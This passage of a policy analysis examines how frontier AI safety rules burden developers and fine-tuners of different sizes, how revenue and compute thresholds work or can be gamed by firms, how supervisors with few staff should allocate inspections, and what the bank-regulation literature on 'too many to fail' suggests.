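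An earlier dispute over the cost of the AI Act shows how much such figures depend on the firm. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an estimate by the policy analyst Ben Mueller that included the hundreds of thousands of euros it costs to set up a quality management system, which is documented procedures for checking a firm's work. European Commission staff left this cost out of their own estimate because most companies that make AI systems already had such a system. Both estimates could be right for different firms, since an established manufacturer of medical devices would already have a system, while a two-year-old start-up would have to build one.

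AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to two other technology rules, and they consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. This is a reason to trust the official estimates a little less, though the models' guesses about staff hours aren't measurements either.

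Large developers seem able to bear the costs of compliance, but the evidence for this doesn't show whether a firm of twenty people could. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit requirement, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage likewise thought that big companies could mostly meet the most intensive European requirements.

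### What a $5 million duty means for different developers

Suppose that all these practices together cost a developer $5 million a year, whatever its size.

| Compared with | The duty comes to |
|---|---|
| $500 million in yearly revenue | 1% |
| $50 million in yearly revenue | 10% |
| A $100 million training run | 5% |
| A $10,000 fine-tune | 500 times the cost |

A frontier start-up pays for compliance with its investors' money, whereas a small bank has to pay out of thin earnings. The second row is therefore less comparable than it looks to the burden on the smallest banks, which spent 8.7% of their running costs on compliance. A start-up that raises $2 billion and sells $40 million of services would spend 12.5% of its revenue on the duty but only 0.25% of what it raised. It has already bought a training run that costs far more than the duty.

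Earlier models cost less to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-3's training run cost $2.1 million and GPT-4's cost $41 million. The $5 million duty would have more than doubled the cost of GPT-3 but added only 12% to the cost of GPT-4. These percentages are somewhat too high because the estimates leave out salaries and failed experiments. The argument from compliance costs has therefore weakened at the frontier as training has become more expensive.

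The argument from economies of scale is weak today for any developer that can train a frontier model, unless safety practices cost far more than $5 million a year. If they cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and half the cost of a $100 million training run. Good security against foreign governments might cost that much. A developer spending $1 billion a year on research could still afford it, but one just above the compute threshold might not be able to.

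The argument is strong for fine-tuners, whatever the exact figure. Even a duty that cost $50,000 to meet would cost five times as much as the $10,000 fine-tune, and most people who adapt a model to their own documents or customers would give up or ignore the law. Most fine-tuning also does little harm, so exempting it makes sense. A fine-tuner that could cause serious harm still needs a duty it can afford to meet, so someone else has to do most of the safety work.

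### Sharing the fixed cost

If 10,000 companies use the same model and each spends $20,000 testing it, they spend $200 million in total, much of it on the same tests. The developer might run those tests once for $5 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on the use of AI can be as onerous as rules on models, partly because they raise costs for everyone who adopts the technology. Requiring the developer to run the shared tests spares small firms from each paying for them, though the developer can't test every use those firms will find for the model.

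Developers can also share tests. If ten developers equally split the cost of writing a $3 million set of biology tests, each pays $300,000. An outside body should probably hold the questions, since a developer could train its model on the answers, intentionally or not, and some biology answers are too dangerous to publish. Industry bodies can spread other costs, such as the cost of drafting contracts. Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the AI Evaluator Forum now recommends standard terms. Small developers without legal departments gain the most from these terms.

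A small developer can use outside evaluators instead of hiring specialists it needs for only a few weeks a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects that no single organization will have all the necessary skills for now, so a lead auditor would subcontract to specialists or form a consortium with them. Small developers could in turn help auditors by giving them more clients. Financial auditors often can't get more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. Under a 10% limit, an auditor needs at least ten clients that pay about the same, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms building frontier systems.

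A shared fund could remove the small developer's disadvantage. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, mainly so that they don't depend on the companies they assess. Such a fund could also divide the cost by revenue. Suppose ten developers each need a $2 million evaluation and together have $10 billion in revenue. A charge of 0.2% of revenue would raise the $20 million needed, and a developer with $50 million in revenue would pay $100,000 instead of $2 million.

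Competition among evaluators could also lower the price of evaluation, but perhaps by lowering its quality. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would require outside evaluation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that auditors would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would save small developers money, but by weakening the public's protection rather than by simplifying the rule.

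### Inherited safety work

A fine-tuner spends the least on safety when it relies on work the original developer has already done. If the developer kept dangerous biology text out of the training data, the fine-tuner gets that protection at no extra cost. It can also learn from the developer's test results what the model could do before fine-tuning. European law supports this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to tell the firms that build on them about a model's capabilities and limitations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

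Companies that adapt another developer's model inherit safety practices best when they fine-tune it on that developer's servers. The developer still controls the weights, so it can test the altered version, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The price a start-up pays to adapt a closed model this way covers most of the practices in the table.

A fine-tuner who downloads a model's weights does not get the developer's monitoring or security staff. The developer's test results may also no longer be accurate, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a safety certificate should name the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and should lapse when any of them changes materially. By that standard, fine-tuning could end the certificate immediately. Giving a model new tools can also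 make earlier test results less relevant. Tests of a model that could only write text reveal little about an agent that can log in to a company's network.

Developers who build on another company's model sometimes inherit little safety work from it. Many people build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but neither company had published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. A fine-tuner may not have the expertise to run dangerous-capability tests itself.

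Automated testing can fill part of the gap. A hosting site could run a standard set of harmful requests against every altered model. This might cost $200 in computing per model, which would add 2% to the cost of a $10,000 fine-tune. The test would show whether a model that used to refuse those requests still does. It would miss dangers that nobody had thought to include, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* describes unstructured testing by people as essential. The automated test is probably enough for a company that has taught a model its product names.

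### Whether the rules reach start-ups

The venture capitalist David Sacks has argued that safety rules written for the largest developers would eventually burden small ones. On 17 October 2026 he criticized Anthropic's draft bill for setting the frontier threshold at 10^25 operations. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

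Sacks and Anthropic had argued about this for a year. In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's "AI czar", he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules to hold back its smaller competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later said that it tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

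The effect on small developers depends heavily on whether the bill has a second threshold in addition to training compute. Anthropic's June framework has one. Training a model above 10^25 operations isn't enough to bring a developer under it. The developer must also exceed one of two financial limits, which are $500 million in annual AI revenue and $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold, $40 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt. The framework's revenue cutoff is also more generous to small firms than the one suggested in Anthropic's 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which was around $100 million.

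The draft bill probably keeps the second threshold, since an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). But the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), mentions the revenue and spending limits only as part of the framework. The draft departs from the framework elsewhere, for example by omitting the licensing of evaluators, which the framework suggested exploring. It may change again, because Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates attacked it as too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

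If the bill had only the compute threshold, Sacks would have a good point about the long run. In 2024 the European Commission said that a handful of companies developed models above 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a later Epoch AI tally of 30 such models, though one company can account for several. The threshold also becomes cheaper to cross. Suppose a training run of that size costs $50 million today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. After five years the run costs $8.4 million, and the $5 million duty rises from 10% to 60% of the training cost. By then such a model would be far behind the frontier, though not necessarily harmless.

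With the second threshold, his claim is mostly wrong, because a start-up can't reach $500 million of AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget just because computing gets cheaper. The framework doesn't define what it means to "develop" a model above 10^25 operations, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning someone else's large model counts. Even if it does, the framework would cover only companies above the revenue or spending limit.

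Exempt firms could still bear some of the cost indirectly. Baker Botts advises companies that build or rely on AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, because these rules are likely to shape future contracts. An exempt start-up might then have to answer a long questionnaire before a bank will buy its product. This would be a burden, but it would probably cost a small fraction of $5 million.

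The same argument took place in Illinois. Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the audit bill there, and replies that the bill applies only to the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic support the bill. It can't hold back competitors it exempts, so the two companies could benefit from the kind of regulatory capture Sacks describes only at the expense of rivals that already earn more than $500 million.

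Large companies don't always want thresholds. Google (2023) objected to a European plan for tiers based on size, number of users, computation or data, arguing that the tiers would fail to identify risk and would "create loopholes and inconsistencies". Google had an interest in avoiding rules aimed at companies like itself, but thresholds do create loopholes.

### How a developer could stay under a line

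A revenue threshold gives a developer only a limited reason to stop growing. Suppose that crossing $500 million brings the $5 million duty, and that the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Staying at $500 million is more profitable only if revenue would otherwise have been below $525 million, the point at which the lost profit equals the $5 million saved. A developer that also fears fines or a court order against its model may give up more profit to stay below the threshold. A start-up that makes no profit on extra sales could stay below it at no immediate cost, although investors usually want growth.

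A firm can stay below a revenue threshold more easily by changing how it counts revenue than by earning less. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI, so a company that adds a chatbot to its phones or office software could claim that customers are paying for the rest of the product. California's law avoids this by counting all revenue, including that of affiliates. Spending thresholds have a similar weakness. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a threshold based on research or capital spending, but the 2026 framework mentions only research. A developer that buys its own chips instead of renting them might be able to record much of the cost as capital spending rather than research, depending on the accounting rules the law adopts.

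A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can cut it by 5% and probably lose very little capability. It can also start from a model that someone else has trained. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists pruning (removing parameters), quantization (storing each parameter with less precision) and sparse upcycling (reusing a trained model's weights to build one with several specialized parts). These methods can all produce a capable model with a fraction of the original computation.

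Clear accounting rules, such as those that Casper and colleagues propose, would close some of these routes. The European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a developer must make its estimate before a large training run and notify the Commission if it expects to exceed the threshold. This makes it harder to pick a convenient method afterwards. But the estimate still comes from the developer, and a regulator would need technical staff to judge whether it is plausible.

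## Limited supervisors and many developers

Most authorities have few technical staff, which is itself a reason to base rules on firm size. The strength of this reason depends on how much harm an hour of inspection prevents at large firms compared with small ones.

### How to divide an inspector's time

The supervisor should keep moving time between firms until the last hour prevents the same expected harm everywhere. If one more hour at firm A would prevent $5,000 of expected harm and the last hour at firm B prevents only $2,000, moving an hour from B to A gains $3,000. The gain shrinks with each move, because inspectors usually find the obvious problems first. Write p(t) for the chance that a firm causes harm in a year when inspectors spend t hours there, and L, as before, for the loss to outsiders. At the best allocation,

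(fall in p(t) from one more hour) × L

is the same at every firm that gets any time. A firm where even the first hour would prevent less than that gets none.

Under this rule, a developer's size matters only if larger developers could do more harm, are more likely to do it, or have risks that inspectors can reduce more easily.

Suppose a supervisor has 100 inspector-weeks a year. It could give five large developers 20 weeks each, or 500 small ones one day each. In 20 weeks, inspectors can interview staff, read internal test results and repeat some of the tests, but in a day they can do little more than check that the right documents exist.

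Suppose also that every developer has a 2% chance of causing serious harm each year, and that each week of inspection removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A large developer could do $1 billion in harm and a small one $10 million. The first week at a large developer prevents $2 million of expected harm, and the 20th still prevents $270,000. The first week at a small developer prevents only $20,000, so the supervisor should spend all its time on the large ones.

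The answer changes if the small developers have adapted powerful open-weight models and could also do $1 billion in harm each. Spending one week at each of 100 small developers would then prevent $200 million of expected harm, compared with about $88 million from spending 20 weeks at each of the five large ones. The supervisor should start moving time to small developers well before they are as dangerous as the large ones. In this example, the first week at a small developer prevents more expected harm than the 20th at a large one once the small developer could do more than about $135 million in harm.

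Even then, the supervisor probably shouldn't spend one day on each of 500 developers. If inspectors need most of a week to understand a developer's systems, one-day visits achieve almost nothing. The supervisor would do better to pick 100 developers at random and spend a week at each. Every small developer would then face a one-in-five chance of a proper inspection, which is enough to encourage care if the fines are large and the developer can pay them.

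American bank supervisors allocate time partly by size. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, analysed the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on US bank holding companies, using a model to separate how much work a bank takes to supervise from how much supervisors worry about it. A bank 10% larger got about 10% more hours, although supervising it took only about 6% more work. The difference reflects supervisors' greater concern about trouble at large banks. Banks with the two worst ratings got more than three times as many hours as banks with the best rating, but fewer than they would have got in the model if hours depended on risk alone. Doubling a bank's hours lowered the chance that it would fail or get a failing rating the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors shifted attention toward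 large banks. Risk at those banks fell, but it rose by more at small banks.

That shift left small banks worse off, but it may still have been worthwhile, because an average across banks gives a tiny bank's failure the same weight as a giant's. A supervisor of AI developers would find the trade-off harder to judge, because it lacks the decades of ratings and failures needed to estimate what an hour of inspection achieves. It would have to guess most of the numbers in the rule.

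### What the AI authorities have to work with

| Authority | Staff and money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, about 35 to 40 of them on the most advanced models; €46.5 million (2025 figure) | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines |
| US center for testing AI (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Tests models that companies agree to share |
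| UK AI Security Institute | More than 150 staff around the end of 2024; about £66 million a year | Tests models before release, but is not a regulator |
| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | New York can bill large developers for its costs | Receive reports; states can seek penalties, mostly from large developers |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

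Most of the Office's staff do other work, such as promoting the European AI industry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the Office's safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), though Stan put the number at 36. The safety and compliance units together have 71 people, and about 40 more posts are expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. It attributes slow hiring largely to EU salaries, which are lower than the industry's. The budget figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which was published in 2025 and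 may be out of date.

The American center has less money and no comparable powers. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets about one-eighth the funding of its British counterpart, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorize funding.

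Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls the UK's AI Security Institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute is a research directorate within a government department, so it can find a dangerous flaw but cannot fine anyone for it. The figure for its staff is probably too low by now. It comes from Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was arguing that the EU should hire more people.

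The capacity of the state offices is much less clear. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, has hired one of Ziosi's co-authors on *Trust but Verify*, so at least some of its recruits know the subject. New York's power to bill large developers matters more in the long run, because it lets the state's office grow with the industry without competing with schools and hospitals for money.

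### How many developers they have to watch

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. If the EU's 36 specialists supervised only those firms, each firm would have about four to seven. That many specialists could get to know a company, although its researchers would still far outnumber them.

The job looks much harder under Epoch AI's projection, which the Center for Data Innovation cites. There would be roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027, about one for each of the same 36 people, and more than 200 by 2030, or more than five each. The American center's $10 million would then come to less than $50,000 per model.

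These figures could overstate or understate a supervisor's workload. Epoch counts models, and one developer can release many. If ten developers had 20 models each, a supervisor would have 200 sets of test results to read but only ten security departments to inspect. However, the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its AI Office has more models to supervise, including Chinese and European ones. Neither count includes the thousands of altered open-weight models.

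### Fewer inspections or no duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a law covering too many models would distract regulators from the most pressing risks, especially since the government has so little technical expertise. They are right about duties that take up a lot of officials' time. If inspectors had to approve every fine-tuned model before release, they would have little time for other work.

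A law can impose duties on developers that the supervisor has no time to inspect, just as every driver has to obey the speed limit although the police watch only a few roads. A shortage of inspectors is a good reason to visit some developers first, but it is not evidence that the others are safe, because the shortage would be the same if they were all dangerous.

American banks with less than $10 billion in assets can go two years between examinations instead of one, but only if they are uncomplicated and already have a satisfactory rating, as Eisenbach and colleagues explain. The lighter schedule therefore depends partly on evidence of safety from earlier examinations, not just on supervisors' limited time. A frontier developer with low revenue gets lighter duties under the state laws without anyone having examined it.

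A supervisor that never visits small developers also can't learn whether it was right to ignore them. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example moves ten of its 100 weeks from the five large developers to ten small ones chosen at random. Each large developer loses its two least valuable weeks, so the supervisor prevents about $2.9 million less in expected harm, roughly 3% of the original $88 million. If one small developer in ten has a serious problem, the ten visits have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That loss seems reasonable, because the visits check an assumption on which the whole allocation depends.

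People also disagree about how supervisors should divide their time between different harms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organization, wants European regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, or set its priorities based on headlines. The two views are partly compatible, because supervisors should start with the most capable models, but after enough time on those, an hour spent on other harms will prevent more damage than another hour spent on the same models.

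Headlines may push supervisors strongly the other way, though. Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), which summarizes an earlier version of the study of Fed hours, reports that when banks in a district got into trouble, supervisors spent less time on small banks and as much as before on large ones. An AI office with 36 specialists would probably do something similar after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

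Authorities may also duplicate each other's work. If the EU, the UK, the US federal government and three American states all begin with the most capable developers, six authorities may question the same five companies while none examines the rest. Once one authority has examined a developer thoroughly and shared its findings, another would learn much less from its first week there. Sharing findings would therefore free time for smaller developers, although trade secrets and national security would limit how much the authorities could share.

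### Duties that take little supervision

A supervisor often doesn't need to visit a developer to check whether it has published something. Less than a month after gaining its powers, the EU AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent separate questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring to a group of developers, including some of the most advanced. A supervisor can easily spot a missing summary and send the same letter to 30 companies, but checking whether their answers are true takes much longer.

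Incident reports take up the supervisor's time only when something has gone wrong. If one in 50 of the 500 small developers reports an incident each year, and each report takes two days to assess, the supervisor spends 20 working days, or four of its 100 inspector-weeks. It can also use the reports to decide which developers to visit. But a developer may not notice an incident, or may keep quiet about it. A fine for failing to report, which California doesn't impose on small frontier developers, would discourage them from hiding incidents, and would take little work to enforce when the harm became public anyway.

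Outsiders can report some of the problems that supervisors miss. According to Politis, the EU AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, members of the public, and companies that build on someone else's model. These companies may be especially useful because a company that uses a model every day can notice faults that its developer has missed. Someone has to sort through the complaints, some of which will be mistaken or malicious.

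Registration could also take little effort. A developer might state its name, a contact, the model it started from and where it offers the modified model. If researchers then found a dangerous flaw in a popular open-weight model, the authority could warn every registered developer that had built on it. Requiring this from everyone who fine-tunes a model would fill the register with harmless projects, so the duty would need limits, perhaps to models with many users or with deliberately weakened safeguards. The people most likely to misuse a model are also the least likely to register it, but their failure to register would give the authority a simple ground for acting against them once it found them.

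### Supervising through other companies

A supervisor can reach many small developers through the few companies they depend on. Suppose the 500 small developers all rent computing power from five cloud providers. The supervisor could spend 20 weeks at each, checking that the company knows who its customers are and acts on reports of misuse. Banks already do similar work for governments when they check their customers for money laundering.

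Cloud providers know who pays them and how much computing each customer uses, but often not what the customer's model does. A customer who wants to hide a large project can also split it across several providers. Inspecting providers therefore works better for tracing a known offender than for discovering dangers.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face can examine the files people upload and count downloads. An authority could ask a hub for its most popular models with weakened safeguards and review those first. Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, but they would be a better guide than the uploader's revenue, which may be zero.

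Private auditors can do detailed work that cloud providers and model hubs cannot. The authority would still have to check the auditors, since the firms they examine usually pay them. If auditors produced 50 reports a year, the authority could repeat five of the audits at four weeks each, using 20 of its 100 weeks. Each time an auditor approved careless work, there would be a one-in-ten chance that an official would redo the audit. This arrangement makes sense for developers that can afford an audit, but not for someone who has spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning.

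Hubs, cloud providers and auditors have a reason to be lenient, because strict checks may drive customers to a competitor. Setting the same minimum duties for every hub, cloud provider or auditor in a market would reduce that pressure, though a foreign competitor could still offer looser checks.

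## Too many to fail among small banks

A supervisor who concentrates on the largest firms is assuming that the small ones will fail one at a time. If many small banks fail together, they can do as much harm as the failure of one very large bank, and the authorities face similar pressure to rescue them. Economists call this "too many to fail".

### Why correlation matters

If 100 banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, ten or more will fail in the same year less than once in ten million years. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all 100 will fail together once in a hundred years.

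Joint failures can be common even if banks aren't identical. Suppose house prices collapse in one year out of 20, and each bank then has a 15% chance of failing, compared with about 0.26% in other years. Each bank's overall chance of failing in a year is still 1%, but ten or more fail together about once in 21 years, which is more often than under perfect correlation, though fewer banks fail each time. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would find the same 1% risk in all these cases.

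The average number of failures is also the same, one a year. If each failure costs outsiders $20 million regardless of whether other banks fail, the expected loss is $20 million a year no matter how correlated the failures are. Shared causes of failure therefore add to the expected loss only if joint failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones.

When small banks fail from a shared cause, their joint failure doesn't always do more harm than separate failures would. A hundred small banks that lend to growers of one crop might all fail in a drought, and large national banks might take over their customers within a week. Joint failures can also do extra harm without a shared cause, for example if one bank fails because of fraud, another fails because of a bad merger, and together they exhaust the deposit insurance fund. If bankers expect the government to rescue them only when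 many banks are in trouble, they also have a reason to take the same risks as other banks.

### A model with two banks

If banks expect to be rescued because failing together would do extra harm, that expectation can make them more likely to fail together. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows how this happens in a model of two banks of equal size. Suppose each bank takes $1 billion in insured deposits and lends it to one of two industries. Their loans succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and independently if they choose different ones. A bank whose loans fail can't repay its depositors, so the regulator pays them and then, before a second and final round of lending, decides what happens to the bank.

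When only one bank fails, the survivor buys it. The other possible buyers are investors from outside banking, who would run it less well and so pay less. The survivor only has to match their offer. When both banks fail, the regulator has to choose between selling to the outsiders and rescuing the banks.

Suppose a bank's second-round loans pay back $2.5 billion with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. They pay back $2 billion on average, so after the $1 billion cost of deposits the bank is worth $1 billion. Outsiders would collect $0.5 billion less when the loans succeed, so the bank is worth 0.8 × 2.0 − 1 = $0.6 billion to them. Selling the bank to outsiders wastes the $0.4 billion difference.

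A rescue avoids that waste, but the government gives up the $0.6 billion sale price and has to find the money elsewhere at short notice. If every dollar it raises in a hurry does 50 cents of damage to the economy, for example through sudden tax increases, forgoing the sale costs $0.3 billion. The regulator rescues the banks if

chance of success × outsiders' shortfall > fiscal cost per dollar × sale price.

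Here that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it rescues both.

The banks know this when they choose an industry. Write q for the chance that a bank's first loans succeed, V for the value of a rescued bank, k for the share its owners keep after the rescue, and D for the profit from buying a failed rival. A bank's expected gain from lending to the same industry as its rival is

q(1 − q) × (kV − D).

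If the banks choose different industries, each has a q(1 − q) chance of failing alone, which leaves its owners with nothing, and the same chance of surviving alone, which lets it make D by buying its rival. If a bank chooses the same industry as its rival, it replaces failing alone with a joint failure and a rescue worth kV, but it gives up the chance to make D.

If the owners keep 70% of a rescued bank worth $1 billion, the rescue is worth $0.7 billion to them. Buying a failed rival brings them only $0.4 billion, so both banks choose to be alike. If each bank's first loans have a 90% chance of succeeding, and the two banks' results are independent, a bank has a 9% chance of surviving while its rival fails. Being alike replaces that chance of buying the rival with an equal additional chance of being rescued, which is worth $0.3 billion more. Each bank therefore gains 0.09 × $0.3 billion,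 or $27 million, on average.

The public loses more than that. If one bank fails, the government owes depositors $1 billion and recovers $0.6 billion from the sale. Raising the other $0.4 billion does $0.2 billion of damage. If both banks fail and are rescued, the government must raise $2 billion, which does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $46 million if the banks choose different industries and $100 million if they choose the same one.

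The regulator could stop this by taking more than 60% of each rescued bank. Its owners would then keep less than $0.4 billion and would rather differ from other banks. But owners with too small a stake may run a bank for their own benefit instead of profit. If owners need at least a 70% stake to run the bank well, the regulator can't take more than 30%.

It could instead promise to rescue only one of two failed banks, chosen at random. That would halve the expected value of rescue to $0.35 billion, just below the profit from buying a rival, and the banks would choose different industries. But once both have failed, rescuing the second as well saves $0.1 billion. The banks can work this out in advance, so they won't believe the promise.

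The model leaves out competition between lenders. If two banks compete for the same borrowers, they may have to charge lower interest, and in the example, losing more than $27 million each this way would outweigh the gain from being alike. Acharya and Yorulmazer accept that competition gives banks a reason to differ, but think banks can share a risk without competing for the same customers, for example by all betting that interest rates will stay low.

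### Why small banks follow large ones

The banks' interests conflict when one is much larger. In the example, a surviving small bank has $1.5 billion left after it repays its depositors, and buying a failed bank costs $0.6 billion for each $1 billion of the failed bank's deposits. The small bank therefore can't buy a rival more than 2.5 times its size. If the large bank is above that limit, the small bank gains nothing by surviving alone, so D is zero and any chance of rescue is a reason to be like the large bank.

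The large bank can expect a rescue whether or not the small bank also fails, because no other bank can afford to buy it. It gains nothing from failing together with the small bank, but if only the small bank fails, the large bank can buy it cheaply. The large bank therefore prefers to choose a different industry from the small one. In the model, neither bank sees the other's choice in time, so each chooses an industry at random and they choose the same one half the time. Real banks can often see what a large competitor is doing, and when they can, the small bank's incentive to copy should matter more.

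American lending before the developing-country debt crisis of 1982–84 fits this pattern. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta's 1987 finding that regional banks followed the lending decisions of 24 large banks. The regional banks may have expected a rescue, but one with no office in Latin America might also reasonably have assumed that a large international bank knew more about the borrowers.

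Dávila and Walther (2018), in *Does Size Matter?*, study how much banks borrow instead of what they lend for. If losses are proportional to size, then once banks have failed, a government has no reason to treat ten banks of size one differently from one bank of size ten. But before any failure, the large bank knows that its own borrowing will affect the size of a bailout, whereas no single small bank can affect it much. The large bank therefore borrows more. Small banks then expect a bigger bailout and borrow more too, which encourages the large bank to borrow still more.

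In the model, fitted to American data from 1990 to 2013, raising the five largest banks' share of all bank assets from 50% to 70% would raise banks' overall debt from 90.1% to 93.6% of assets. The share of assets funded by owners' money would fall by about a third, from 9.9% to 6.4%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the model accounts for only about half of the actual difference in borrowing between large and small banks.

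In the model, the best capital requirement is the same for every bank, though it restrains large banks more because they would otherwise borrow more. A regulator that taxed borrowing instead would charge large banks an extra 0.4%, or $400 million on $100 billion of debt. By design, the model assumes that a large bank's failure does no more harm per dollar than a small bank's, so any extra harm would be a further reason for stricter rules for large banks.

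### Why limits on size don't solve the problem

*Too Correlated to Fail* (Chari 2014) argues that limiting the size of banks may not remove the danger large banks pose, because small banks could hold scaled-down copies of a large bank's loans. A shock that would have ruined the large bank would then ruin all the small ones, and the government would face the same losses and the same pressure to intervene.

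Chari also shows why small banks might choose to be copies of one another. In his example, banks lend for mortgages in New York or Florida. Each state has a 5% chance of a housing collapse, and the two never collapse together. A dollar of mortgages returns $1.50 if the borrowers repay, but 30% of borrowers default in a collapse and 10% otherwise. The government steps in only if more than 25% of all mortgages fail. It then makes good every failed mortgage and taxes the banks to pay for it.

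If every bank splits its lending between the states, at most 20% of mortgages fail and there is never a bailout. But suppose all banks but one lend only in New York. The table shows what the remaining bank would earn per dollar.

| Event | Chance | Lends only in New York | Splits between the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 90% | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| New York collapses | 5% | $1.50 less the tax | $1.50 less the tax |
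| Florida collapses | 5% | $1.35 | $1.20 |

The bank does better by joining the others in New York, because the government will cover a collapse there but not one in Florida. The average gain is only three quarters of a cent per dollar, but the bank gives up nothing to get it. If the others were in Florida, the same reasoning could lead every bank there.

But if all the others split their lending, the bank does best to split too, as long as it dislikes risk. So the expectation of rescue can lead to herding in this example, but doesn't have to. Size limits would also still have some use even if Chari's argument is right, because they would remove the large bank in Dávila and Walther's model, whose heavy borrowing encourages the rest to borrow more. But small banks would still have a reason to make the same loans.

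Restoy makes a similar point about real banking systems. Small banks often depend on one region or industry, and several small or medium-sized banks with similar business models have failed together and caused systemic crises, for example when housing markets collapsed.

### Evidence that governments delay closures

In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç tested whether governments are more lenient when many banks are weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other firms bought 32. Governments kept 34 of those 40 banks running.

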